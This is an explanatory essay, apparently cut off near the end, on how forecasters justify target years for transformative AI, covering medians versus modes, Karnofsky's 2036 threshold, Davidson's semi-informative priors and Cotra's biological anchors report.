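# How forecasters justify specific target dates for transformative AI

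## What a forecast date says

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level of ability or effect on the world. AI researchers, economists, grant-making foundations, company executives and professional forecasters publish them. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on how to grade such forecasts, notes that investors, regulators and people planning a career consult them. Most timelines concern either transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019), written for that foundation, defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters differ on exactly what qualifies.

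The public mostly hears these forecasts as single years, such as 2027, 2030, 2036 or 2043. Careful forecasters hold a timeline distribution, which gives a probability for each possible arrival date and usually stretches over decades. The year is one feature chosen from that distribution, though sometimes it isn't a feature of the distribution at all.

### Five meanings of “AI by 2030”

The year in a forecast of “AI by 2030” may be a median, the date by which the writer gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived, or a mode, the single most likely year. A mode is a much weaker commitment than it sounds, because the writer has only rated 2030 above every other year and may give it a probability of a few per cent.

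A forecast date can also mark the year by which the probability of transformative AI reaches a low threshold. Open Philanthropy gave a probability of at least 10% by 2036, as Muehlhauser explains, and someone who holds that view can still expect 2036 to pass without transformative AI. A company that aims to build something by 2030 is stating a goal, and its managers may privately think they have a one-in-three chance of meeting it.

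Finally, the year may be the setting of a story. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about a rapid AI takeoff, had to be set in some year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, recalls that basically the whole team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely one. Readers gave the year more weight than that. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), for example, counted down to "that prophesied AGI moment".

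In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that academics may hope people hear a named year as a median, but most people hear it as the moment when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

### One distribution, many dates

A hypothetical forecast shows how much these readings can differ. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives the wait for some well-defined AI milestone a lognormal distribution, with a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 1. This means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the wait is as likely to be more than double the median as it is to be less than half of it. One standard deviation is a factor of about 2.7, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 3.7 and 27 years.

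The cumulative probability, the chance that the milestone has arrived within $t$ years, is then

$$F(t)=\Phi\left(\ln\frac{t}{10}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. At $t=10$ the logarithm is zero and $F$ is 50%, as it should be for a median.

The mode is at $10/e$, about 3.7 years, which falls in 2030, so this forecaster can call 2030 the most likely year. But the chance of arrival by the mode, $F(3.7)$, is only 16%, and by the end of 2030 it is just 18%. The peak comes so early because the distribution is skewed. A fair amount of probability is concentrated in the first few years, while the right tail, the probability on dates much later than the median, is spread thinly over a very long period. The peak is also low. The forecaster gives 2030 about 6.5%, only some two percentage points more than the 4.2% or so for 2036, the last year before the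 median date.

The mean wait is $10\sqrt{e}$, or about 16.5 years, which puts the mean date in mid-2043. The small chance of a very long wait raises the mean so much that the milestone has a 69% chance of arriving before that date. The mean would be useful to someone who had to pay a fixed sum every year until arrival, but it would mislead nearly everyone as an answer to “when do you expect it?”

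The 80% interval runs from the date with a 10% cumulative probability to the date with a 90% one. Here it runs from 2.8 to 36 years away, or from late 2029 to the start of 2063. The forecaster assigns a 20% probability to outcomes outside it.

A planner may also need the hazard rate, which is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. In the example, the hazard rate is about 1% in the first year, rises to about 8% around the seventh, and falls to about 5% by the thirtieth. It peaks later than the mode. Seen from the start, arrival in year seven is less likely than arrival in year four, but by year seven the forecaster has ruled out arrival in the first six years, which makes each remaining year more likely.

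Confusing these statistics can mislead readers about how much a forecast has changed. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, had pushed back its prediction. The group's forecasts had lengthened somewhat, but in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) it complained that The Guardian, The Independent and others had compared an old modal year with the output of a new model, run with median parameters. Such a run sets every input to its median value, and its result can differ noticeably from the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs. In the invented forecast, a journalist who compared last month's mode with this month's median would report a delay of more than six years, even though the forecaster had not changed any probabilities.

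Real distributions can have heavier tails than the lognormal one. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, published a curve for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Forethought, its mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. A lognormal curve with the same median and 27% of its probability up to the peak would reach 90% before 2040. Kokotajlo's tail is much heavier, so "2028" and "2030" are both poor summaries of what he believed.

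### Adding a chance of “never”

So far the example has assumed that the milestone certainly arrives. Most people who think about it would allow some chance that it doesn't, because of an earlier catastrophe, say, or a lasting ban. Suppose the forecaster gives “never” 20% and keeps the lognormal curve for the remaining 80%. Every cumulative probability shrinks by a fifth:

| Point on the original curve | Wait in years | Date | Chance by then | Chance by then, with 20% on “never” |
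|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% threshold | 2.8 | late 2029 | 10% | 8% |
| Mode | 3.7 | autumn 2030 | 16% | 13% |
| Median | 10 | start of 2037 | 50% | 40% |
| Mean | 16.5 | mid-2043 | 69% | 55% |
| 90% threshold | 36 | start of 2063 | 90% | 72% |

The new median is the date at which the old curve reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The old curve takes about 13.75 years to reach that level, so the median moves from the start of 2037 to autumn 2040. The 80% interval no longer has an upper end, because the cumulative probability never reaches 90%. The mode doesn't move, so a forecaster who quotes only a modal year doesn't convey the chance of "never", even though "never" is now several times more probable than any single year.

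*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that any probability on "never", however small, makes the mean arrival time infinite or undefined. A conditional mean, which averages only the cases in which AGI does arrive, can still be calculated and would be 16.5 years here. The essay suggests that most people who state a timeline probably mean the median. One commenter replied that he usually thinks in modes, which makes his timelines sound shorter.

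Serious surveys also include conditions of this kind, which readers easily overlook. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, got a median year for AGI of 2050 from its experts. Lee reports that this date assumes most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived, which the experts gave an 80% chance. The panel's "2050" therefore implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%. This figure is approximate because both the date and the 80% are medians across respondents. The 20% chance that the condition isn't met includes arrival after 2100 as well as no arrival.

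### A date for what?

This arithmetic helps only if forecaster and reader have the same event in mind. An Automated Coder is AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Lee notes that Lifland's median date for an Automated Coder was early 2032 before a revision in April 2026. His median for AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project. He based both dates on the same evidence, but they were about three years apart, and a headline could have reported either as his forecast for "AI".

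Changes in the wider economy may take longer still. Muehlhauser notes in a footnote that developments in AI might "lock in" an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution well before the world feels most of it, much as the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been all but certain by 1810. A date such as 2036 therefore refers to when someone develops transformative AI, which may be well before most of its effects appear in growth statistics or daily life.

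Which of two groups expects AI sooner can depend on the milestone. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* surveyed readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, offering 21 answers from 2026 to "never". The median answer was 2035 for AI that can do the intellectual tasks of human experts and 2038.5 for "the singularity", usually understood as runaway technological growth. On LessWrong, a forum with an overlapping readership, the medians were 2030 and 2040. LessWrong respondents therefore expected expert-level AI five years sooner but the singularity slightly later, which makes it hard to say which forum had the shorter timelines. The respondents were self-selected, so the years themselves deserve little weight.

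Of the terms forecasters use, "AGI" varies the most in meaning, so people who agree about every measured capability can still give dates decades apart. Helen Toner lists several ways its definitions differ: whether AI must match people or exceed them, whether physical tasks count, whether "most" tasks suffice, and whether the test is valuable work or efficient learning. She notes that these differences once seemed harmless, because a system that improved smoothly from mouse level to human level would have passed all the tests at about the same time. Actual systems have been far more uneven. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd found the models of early 2026 superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others, and concluded that they were not AGI. An article in *Nature* that February argued that frontier AI already was. The correct date is therefore in the past on the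 loosest definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a demanding definition that compares AI with the top tenth of human professionals and also caps its cost, and the experts' median date for meeting it is decades away.

### “AGI 2027”

The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm Air Street Capital, gives a date for AGI with no further detail. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine predictions, one of which reads, in full, “AGI 2027.” The other eight each describe an event, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, published on 8 October, Benaich (2026) promised as usual to grade the report's predictions later.

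State of AI Report (2026) requires its own predictions to have “a named event, a threshold, a deadline”. In 2025 the report predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that spending on advertising aimed at agents would reach $5 billion. People did start to shop through agents, but the editors recorded a miss because the evidence established neither figure. “AGI 2027” doesn't meet this standard because it names no event that can be checked. Lee judges it the only one of the nine that nobody can grade, because a year from now one reader will insist that AGI is here and another that it is far off, and neither will be able to prove the other wrong.

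Even the deadline is unclear. If the next edition also appears in October, the editors will have to grade the prediction with almost three months of 2027 left. They also gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether 2027 is their median, their mode or only rhetorical.

The editors' omission is partly defensible. Lee allows that the line may be more a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement, and that leaving out the definition could be the honest choice when any definition settles the answer in advance. The series has also defined the term loosely before. Benaich (2025), in *2025年人工智能现状报告*, a Chinese site's copy of the previous edition, concedes that AGI has no agreed definition and uses it for machines that could match human intelligence, which still isn't a test anyone could run. A Hong Kong column, etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* (2026), supplied its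 own definition, telling readers that the report had predicted “in an extremely certain tone” the birth in 2027 of AI that exceeds broad human intelligence, although the report had stated neither that certainty nor that threshold.

A forecast with an early date can still be specific enough to dispute, unlike a bare “AGI 2027”. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. The forecast describes systems that work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, with more skill than the most capable humans, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

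Four questions help in interpreting a forecast year. The first is which milestone the year refers to, and whether two people who disagree about AI would agree that it had been reached. The second is which point of the forecaster's probability distribution the year marks, such as the median, the mode or a 10% threshold, and how much probability the forecaster leaves for later dates and for "never". Some years mark no point at all because they are goals or the settings of stories. The third is what evidence supports the year, since a trend in computing power, a survey and a hunch can all produce the same year but would be wrong for different reasons. The fourth is what conditions the forecast assumes, since a forecast that assumes no war, no deliberate slowdown, or arrival before 2100 covers only some of the possible futures.

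## 2036: a planning threshold and a calculation from past failures

The year 2036 is 20 years after May 2016, when Open Philanthropy was about to make risks from advanced AI a major priority and its head, Holden Karnofsky, had to explain why. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he put the chance of transformative AI within the next 20 years at 10% or more. He didn't tie the date to any event, so if he had written the post in 2018, the year would presumably be 2038. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the same foundation, kept 2036 partly for comparison with Karnofsky's claim and used a very different method to reach 8% for AGI.

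### Why a 10% chance was enough

Karnofsky was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or higher, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or higher. He counted three kinds of AI as transformative. The first could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The second could do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of its wages. The third was AI technologies, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that themselves cause a change as large as the industrial revolution. This definition is broader than AGI, and his probability depended on there being many ways to meet it.

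In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained that he chose 20 years because philanthropy is often slow to produce results, especially when it helps a research field grow. He argued that a foundation should therefore treat something 20 years away as urgent. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI in that period was negligible, he would still have funded work on AI risk, but with lower priority. He had once taken seriously the objection that AI methods will change so much before AI becomes transformative that today's safety research won't apply, but this is less of a concern if transformative AI arrives soon.

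Karnofsky thought the stakes were so much higher than those of the foundation's work on US policy that they more than made up for odds of only 10%. A hypothetical example shows why a low threshold can settle such a decision. Suppose a programme costs $100 million, does $10 billion worth of good if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and does none otherwise. It breaks even at a probability of 1%. At 10% the expected benefit is ten times the cost and at 40% it is forty times, but a funder deciding only whether to start just needs to know that the probability is clearly above 1%. A funder deciding how fast to spend needs a more precise estimate, because 10% and 40% call for quite different budgets.

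Karnofsky's 2016 decision was also fairly small. He mainly committed senior staff time, which was scarcer than money, and promised a formal review after about a year.

In arguments of this kind, a large enough payoff seems to justify acting on any probability, however small. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and Karnofsky had himself criticised earlier arguments about AI risk for it. He defended his use of 10% by saying that he could distinguish it from other probabilities. For instance, he gave a probability of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. He also listed findings that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems in AI, or lower odds from his technical advisers. This answers reasonably well the charge that he picked a number because nobody could rule it out, but it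 is less convincing to a reader who doubts the advisers.

### What the 2016 estimate rested on

Karnofsky found surveys and trends of little help. In the survey he considered most useful, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. Comparisons between computers and the brain suggested that affordable hardware might already match the brain's processing power, but that gave little indication of when anyone would write the software.

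Karnofsky put more weight on long conversations with three friends who worked in machine learning: Dario Amodei (now Anthropic's chief executive), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. An important question was whether AI would need many specialised insights or only a few general ones. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had recently made the second look more plausible. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best program's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%, and the same general approach was working on speech, Go and Atari games. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that deep learning plus one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope would be enough.

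The three advisers and three other early-career researchers then listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. It wasn't clear that the list was long, many of the problems might share solutions, and none obviously required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the contributors' views pointed to a probability of at least 10% for transformative AI within 20 years, and Karnofsky based his number largely on them. He didn't publish the list, and he said he couldn't expect to convince outsiders with undocumented conversations. He also allowed that forecasting transformative AI might be entirely futile.

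Karnofsky's advisers were his friends, and they were young and unrepresentative. He acknowledged the risk of an echo chamber. To find critics, the foundation asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers outside its circle. It held 25 and met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. However, a few prominent researchers it suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had given the subject little thought, so the search was less reassuring than the number of conversations suggests. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic himself, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

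### The rest of the distribution, in 2021

Five years later, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gave probabilities of transformative AI for more dates: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He also defined the milestone more specifically, as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

His median was therefore 2060, and he gave a one-third probability that transformative AI would arrive after this century or never. If "more than 10%" means exactly 10%, the implied hazard rate averages 0.7% a year up to 2036, the year that became associated with him, then 2.4% a year until 2060 and 1% a year for the rest of the century.

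Karnofsky's lower bound stayed at 10%, although the window had shrunk from 20 years to 15. Someone who gave exactly 10% in 2016 and assumed a constant hazard rate would have lowered the figure to 7.6% after five years without transformative AI, given no other evidence. To stay above 10%, that person would have had to take the progress in those years as evidence that transformative AI was more likely by 2036. Since both of Karnofsky's figures are lower bounds, they don't show how much his view changed.

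Most of the essay is about the burden of proof. Many people find claims about transformative AI too wild to accept without overwhelming evidence, and Karnofsky tried to express this reaction as explicit starting probabilities. In one version, human history will span 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, so any given century has only a tiny chance of being the most important. Karnofsky gave this century a 15–30% chance. He replied that this century is already unusual, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. Such considerations brought him to roughly 1 in 1,000 for a given century, and he admitted that other evidence still had to close a gap of about a hundredfold.

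Karnofsky conceded that two centuries of world economic growth at a few per cent a year made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier. Over a much longer period growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that acceleration reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. This supports his 50% probability of transformative AI by 2060 more than his 10% by 2036. His argument about past hype was stronger. Researchers were too optimistic between 1956 and 1973, but after that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, so the record isn't one of constant false alarms.

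Karnofsky also distrusted any rule of thumb that would reliably lead people living in the most important century to conclude that they weren't. That is a fair objection to refusing to look at the evidence, but it doesn't make any prediction more likely to be true. In *AI Timelines*, a later essay in the series, he compared the situation to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when waiting for expert consensus would have wasted time. He argued that no field of experts on AI forecasting existed and that people should act before one did.

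### How he combined his sources

The same essay lists the reports behind the three probabilities. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022), Simon and Vasco fitted curves to the three sources that gave dated probabilities and compared the results with Karnofsky's figures. The sources were a survey of AI researchers, Davidson's report, and the biological anchors report, which estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need.

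| Estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Survey, as he read it | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors, as he read it | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Davidson's central estimate | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Range of Simon and Vasco's fitted curves | 8–25% | 11–42% | 18–80% |

Simon and Vasco judged the forecasts reasonable overall but complained that Karnofsky never explained how he got from the sources to his own numbers or how much weight he gave each source. They also wanted a more precise definition of transformative AI, such as a single threshold for economic growth.

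Karnofsky's 50% by 2060 is higher than all their fitted curves, mostly because of how the curves were fitted. Simon and Vasco matched each curve only to the probabilities for 2036 and 2100, and acknowledged that the curves were less accurate in between. Their survey curves give 41% or 42% for 2060, though they had read 49% off the survey itself. Including Davidson's report among the forecasts is also questionable, because Karnofsky had listed it under the burden of proof, as a place to start before looking at AI in any detail. But the missing weights are a real problem, because a reader who came to distrust the survey couldn't work out how the 50% should change.

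### Laplace's rule

Davidson asked what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Once a year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about chess programs, image recognition or language models. Davidson defined AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost.

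The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had studied a similar problem. Suppose you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last $n$ days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at first that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After $n$ sunrises, the probability of another one tomorrow is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. This is the fraction of successes you would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the $n$ sunrises.

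For AGI the record consists of failures, so the chance of success in the next year is $1/(n+2)$. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, which gives 1/66 for 2021. To get the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, Davidson multiplied the chances of failure in each of the next 16 years and subtracted the product from 1:

$$1-\frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81}=1-\frac{65}{81}\approx 20\%.$$

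Davidson rejected this answer. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. These odds are implausibly high for an ambitious research project, so the estimate for 2020 is still too high even though the 64 failures lower it a lot. The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of AGI within the first ten years becomes 99% if each trial lasts a month instead of a year, and 83% if each lasts two years.

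### A more believable first year

Davidson kept Laplace's method and replaced the 50%. Let the first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of research produces AGI, be $1/N$. In the simplest version one imaginary success goes with $N-1$ imaginary failures. After $n$ real failures the chance of success in the next year is then $1/(N+n)$. The terms cancel as before, and the chance of AGI within the next $m$ years is

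$$P=1-\frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1}=\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}.$$

With $N=2$, the formula is Laplace's rule. Setting $n=64$ and $m=16$ gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 for any other starting view. $N$ is easy to interpret because the formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first $N-1$ years.

| First-trial probability | Median wait, as seen in 1956 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
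| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 9% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 years | 0.5% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%. His preferred value is 1/300, which implies a 4% chance by 2036.

The decades of failure are weak evidence for anyone who expected AGI to be hard from the start. With $N=300$ and no failures on record, the chance of AGI over 16 years would be 5.1%. The 64 failures lower it to 4.2%. Davidson concluded that a forecaster who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must be relying on a prior belief that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, because the failures since 1956 are not enough to justify so low a probability.

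The number of imaginary successes determines how quickly failure changes the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century of research fails. With one imaginary success, the annual chance falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one, it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson found the last two changes implausible and mostly used one imaginary success. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, using half an imaginary success instead would lower the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

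### Where 1/300 comes from

The calculation now depends on $N$, which Davidson estimated from four reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble the development of AGI in some respect. He thought the most informative was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failed projects, he chose a conservative estimate of 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success within a century of effort. His optimistic estimate was 1/50.

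The other reference classes mostly set upper limits on the first-trial probability. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, and if history contains two of them, the probability should be below 1/130. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies, and since few of these will succeed in any one decade, the probability for each should be below 1/100. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in each year of research. This class had the best data of the four, but Davidson considered it the least relevant. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He called all the arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

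The start date makes less difference than one might expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting from 2000 gives 4.8% by 2036 and counting from 1945 gives 4.1%. One could argue for starting much earlier, because people have been trying to automate work since the first civilisations. When Davidson weighted earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate was about 3%. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial would cut it to 0.2%, but a year in the Bronze Age contributed far less technical progress than a recent one.

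### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for research, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. So Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI. He assumed that the calendar-year answer would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. AI was growing at about 11%, judging by the number of published papers. On a logarithmic scale this is about 2.5 times as fast, so each calendar year counts as about 2.5 ordinary ones. The 64 past years become about 159 trials, the 16 future years become about 40, and with $N=300$ the formula gives

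$$P\approx\frac{40}{300+159+40-1}\approx 8\%.$$

Past failures count for more on this definition as well, but for a large $N$ the extra trials still to come matter more.

Davidson's last definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train a single AI system. To choose the first-trial probability, he had to decide how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, about the time total research effort had taken to double. This suggested that one doubling of research is worth five or six doublings of computation. He then assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold by 2036, and that the most expensive training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion by then, up from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in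 2020. If one doubling of research is worth five doublings of computation, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% with the $100 million run and 13% with the $100 billion run. He raised his central figure for this definition to 15%, mainly by giving half the weight to a much later start date, when computers first became powerful enough to run something like a brain.

Davidson now had central answers of 4%, 8% and 15%. For his final estimate, he intuitively chose initial weights of 30% for each definition and 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusted them according to how well each version had predicted the lack of AGI so far. The result was 8% by 2036, with pessimistic inputs giving 1% and optimistic inputs 18%. In Epoch AI's guide, the central curve reaches 10% only in about 2044, and its median lies beyond 2100.

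### What the 8% can support

The calculation is less objective than it looks. Davidson lists defensible first-trial probabilities from 1/3,000 to 1/50, and the calendar-year answer varies by a factor of 24 across them. Choosing among them depends on whether AGI is more like a typical scientific goal or a once-in-history transformation, which the formula can't settle. He also sometimes checked his inputs by asking whether the resulting probabilities looked reasonable, so the output partly depends on what he already believed. The similarity between his 8% and Karnofsky's 10% isn't independent confirmation, because the two worked for the same foundation and Karnofsky commented on the report.

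Davidson also acknowledged that his vague comparisons with past technologies would probably give the same answer if he made the definition of AGI slightly easier or harder to meet. Another weakness he acknowledged is that the method assumes the same chance of success in every trial, whereas real research might have to complete several steps in order. When he modelled such steps, the chance of success was much lower in the early years, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

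The largest omission, a deliberate one, is that the person in isolation doesn't know how close AI is to AGI or how fast it is improving. Many people would consider this the most important evidence. In 2021 Davidson thought leaving it out made his probabilities for the next few years too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI.

Davidson defended the result as a prior, a probability to hold before looking at the details and to revise afterwards. Karnofsky used it the same way. He noted that Davidson's figures were lower than his own but not much lower, and inferred that the detailed evidence didn't have to be enormously strong to support his. By Bayes' rule, moving from 8% to 10% by 2036 requires evidence that is only about 1.3 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Moving from Davidson's 13% to Karnofsky's 50% by 2060 requires evidence that is almost seven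 times as likely, and moving from 20% to two thirds by 2100 requires eight times. So the prior alone nearly justifies the 2016 threshold, while the later figures depend mainly on the evidence that Davidson left out.

### The window in 2026

By October 2026, slightly more than half of Karnofsky's 20 years had passed, and almost six of Davidson's 16. If the only new evidence were that transformative AI hadn't arrived, both estimates should have fallen. A 10% chance spread evenly over 20 years would leave about 5% for the remainder. In Davidson's calendar-year version with $N=300$, six more failures give $n=70$ and $m=10$ at the end of 2026, and the chance by 2036 drops from 4.2% to 2.6%. Updating the version based on computation would also require replacing Davidson's guesses about spending with what companies have actually spent.

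Many forecasts are higher than Davidson's 8% by 2036. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians from early 2026 for AI that equals top experts both fall before 2036, so both gave it more than a 50% chance by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, by contrast, gave AGI less than a 50% chance even by 2050. To raise Davidson's 8% to 50%, the evidence about AI itself would have to be more than 11 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Lifland and Kokotajlo evidently think the evidence is at least that strong. Their reasons have to come from what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving, which the person in isolation never hears about.

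## 2050 and 2040: dates from estimates of computing power

The year before Davidson's report appeared, his colleague Ajeya Cotra built a forecast around computing power. She began three months after GPT-2's release and finished most of the work in July 2020, a month after GPT-3's. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked people not to share its main charts separately from the report, because it might contain errors and its conclusions weren't Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The report still became the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

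Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, and when somebody would be able to afford it. According to Simon and Vasco, she counted an AI as transformative if using it wherever profitable would raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year.

### How much computation training might take

Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would need, so Cotra estimated the computation in several biological processes that might be comparable, which are called biological anchors.

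The smallest anchor is the computation one human brain performs in early life. If a brain performs the equivalent of $10^{15}$ FLOP a second, it performs about $10^{24}$ FLOP in its first 30 years, about three times as many as GPT-3's training used. This anchor is very optimistic, because a newborn's brain already has whatever evolution built into it. The largest anchor is the computation performed by all animals over the course of evolution. It assumes that $10^{21}$ animals are alive at a time, nearly all as simple as nematode worms, and that each performs $10^4$ FLOP a second. Over $10^{16}$ seconds, the total is $10^{41}$ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives $10^{45}$, which is more than these inputs imply.

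Cotra put most of her weight between these extremes, on an artificial neural network about ten times the size of a human brain. Its training cost depends on how many examples it needs and how long each one lasts. She extrapolated from smaller models to a median of about 22 trillion examples. The length of an example is the effective horizon, roughly the time the model has to act before it can tell how well it has done. A language model finds out after every word, but a model that learns to run research projects might have to wait months. In round numbers, the training computation is

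$$C\approx 10^{16}\times H\times(2.2\times10^{13}),$$

where $10^{16}$ is the FLOP for each second of the model's experience and $H$ is the horizon in seconds. A horizon of half a minute gives about $7\times10^{30}$ FLOP and a horizon of a year gives about $7\times10^{36}$. Making the horizon a thousand times longer adds three orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

| Anchor | Weight | Rough requirement (FLOP) |
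|---|---|---|
| A human brain's first 30 years | 5% | $10^{24}$, before adjustments |
| Brain-like network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 20% | $10^{31}$ |
| Brain-like network, horizon of hours to days | 30% | $10^{34}$ |
| Brain-like network, horizon of weeks to years | 15% | $10^{37}$ |
| Network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% | $10^{33}$ |
| All of evolution | 10% | $10^{41}$ |
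| None, because every anchor is far too low | 10% | higher still |

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* says the last 10% allows for the possibility that all the anchors greatly underestimate the requirement. The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude.

In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman mainly criticized this "ecumenical" way of combining the anchors. He argued that a weighted average makes sense if the anchors are rival theories and only one can be right. But if they are rough measurements of the same quantity, the more precise ones should count for more, and the combined estimate should be narrower than any of them. However, Astral Codex Ten found that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecaster who kept only the brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days would get almost the same date as the weighted average gives.

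### From computation to a year

Cotra then forecast how much computation the largest training run could use in each future year. This depends on how much a developer will spend, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use each FLOP. She expected the number of FLOP a dollar buys to double about every 2.5 years, and algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result at roughly the same pace. Spending could rise much faster, but only temporarily.

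If the product of these three trends grows by a factor of $g$ each year, it takes $1/\log_{10}g$ years to grow by an order of magnitude. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected growth by a factor of 3.6 a year, and the factor turned out to be 10.7. The slowest case in the table is the growth that remains in Cotra's forecast once spending stops growing.

| Growth per year | Years per order of magnitude | Years for 3 orders | Years for 12 orders |
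|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74× (hardware and algorithms only) | 4.2 | 12 | 50 |
| 3.6× (Cotra's forecast) | 1.8 | 5 | 22 |
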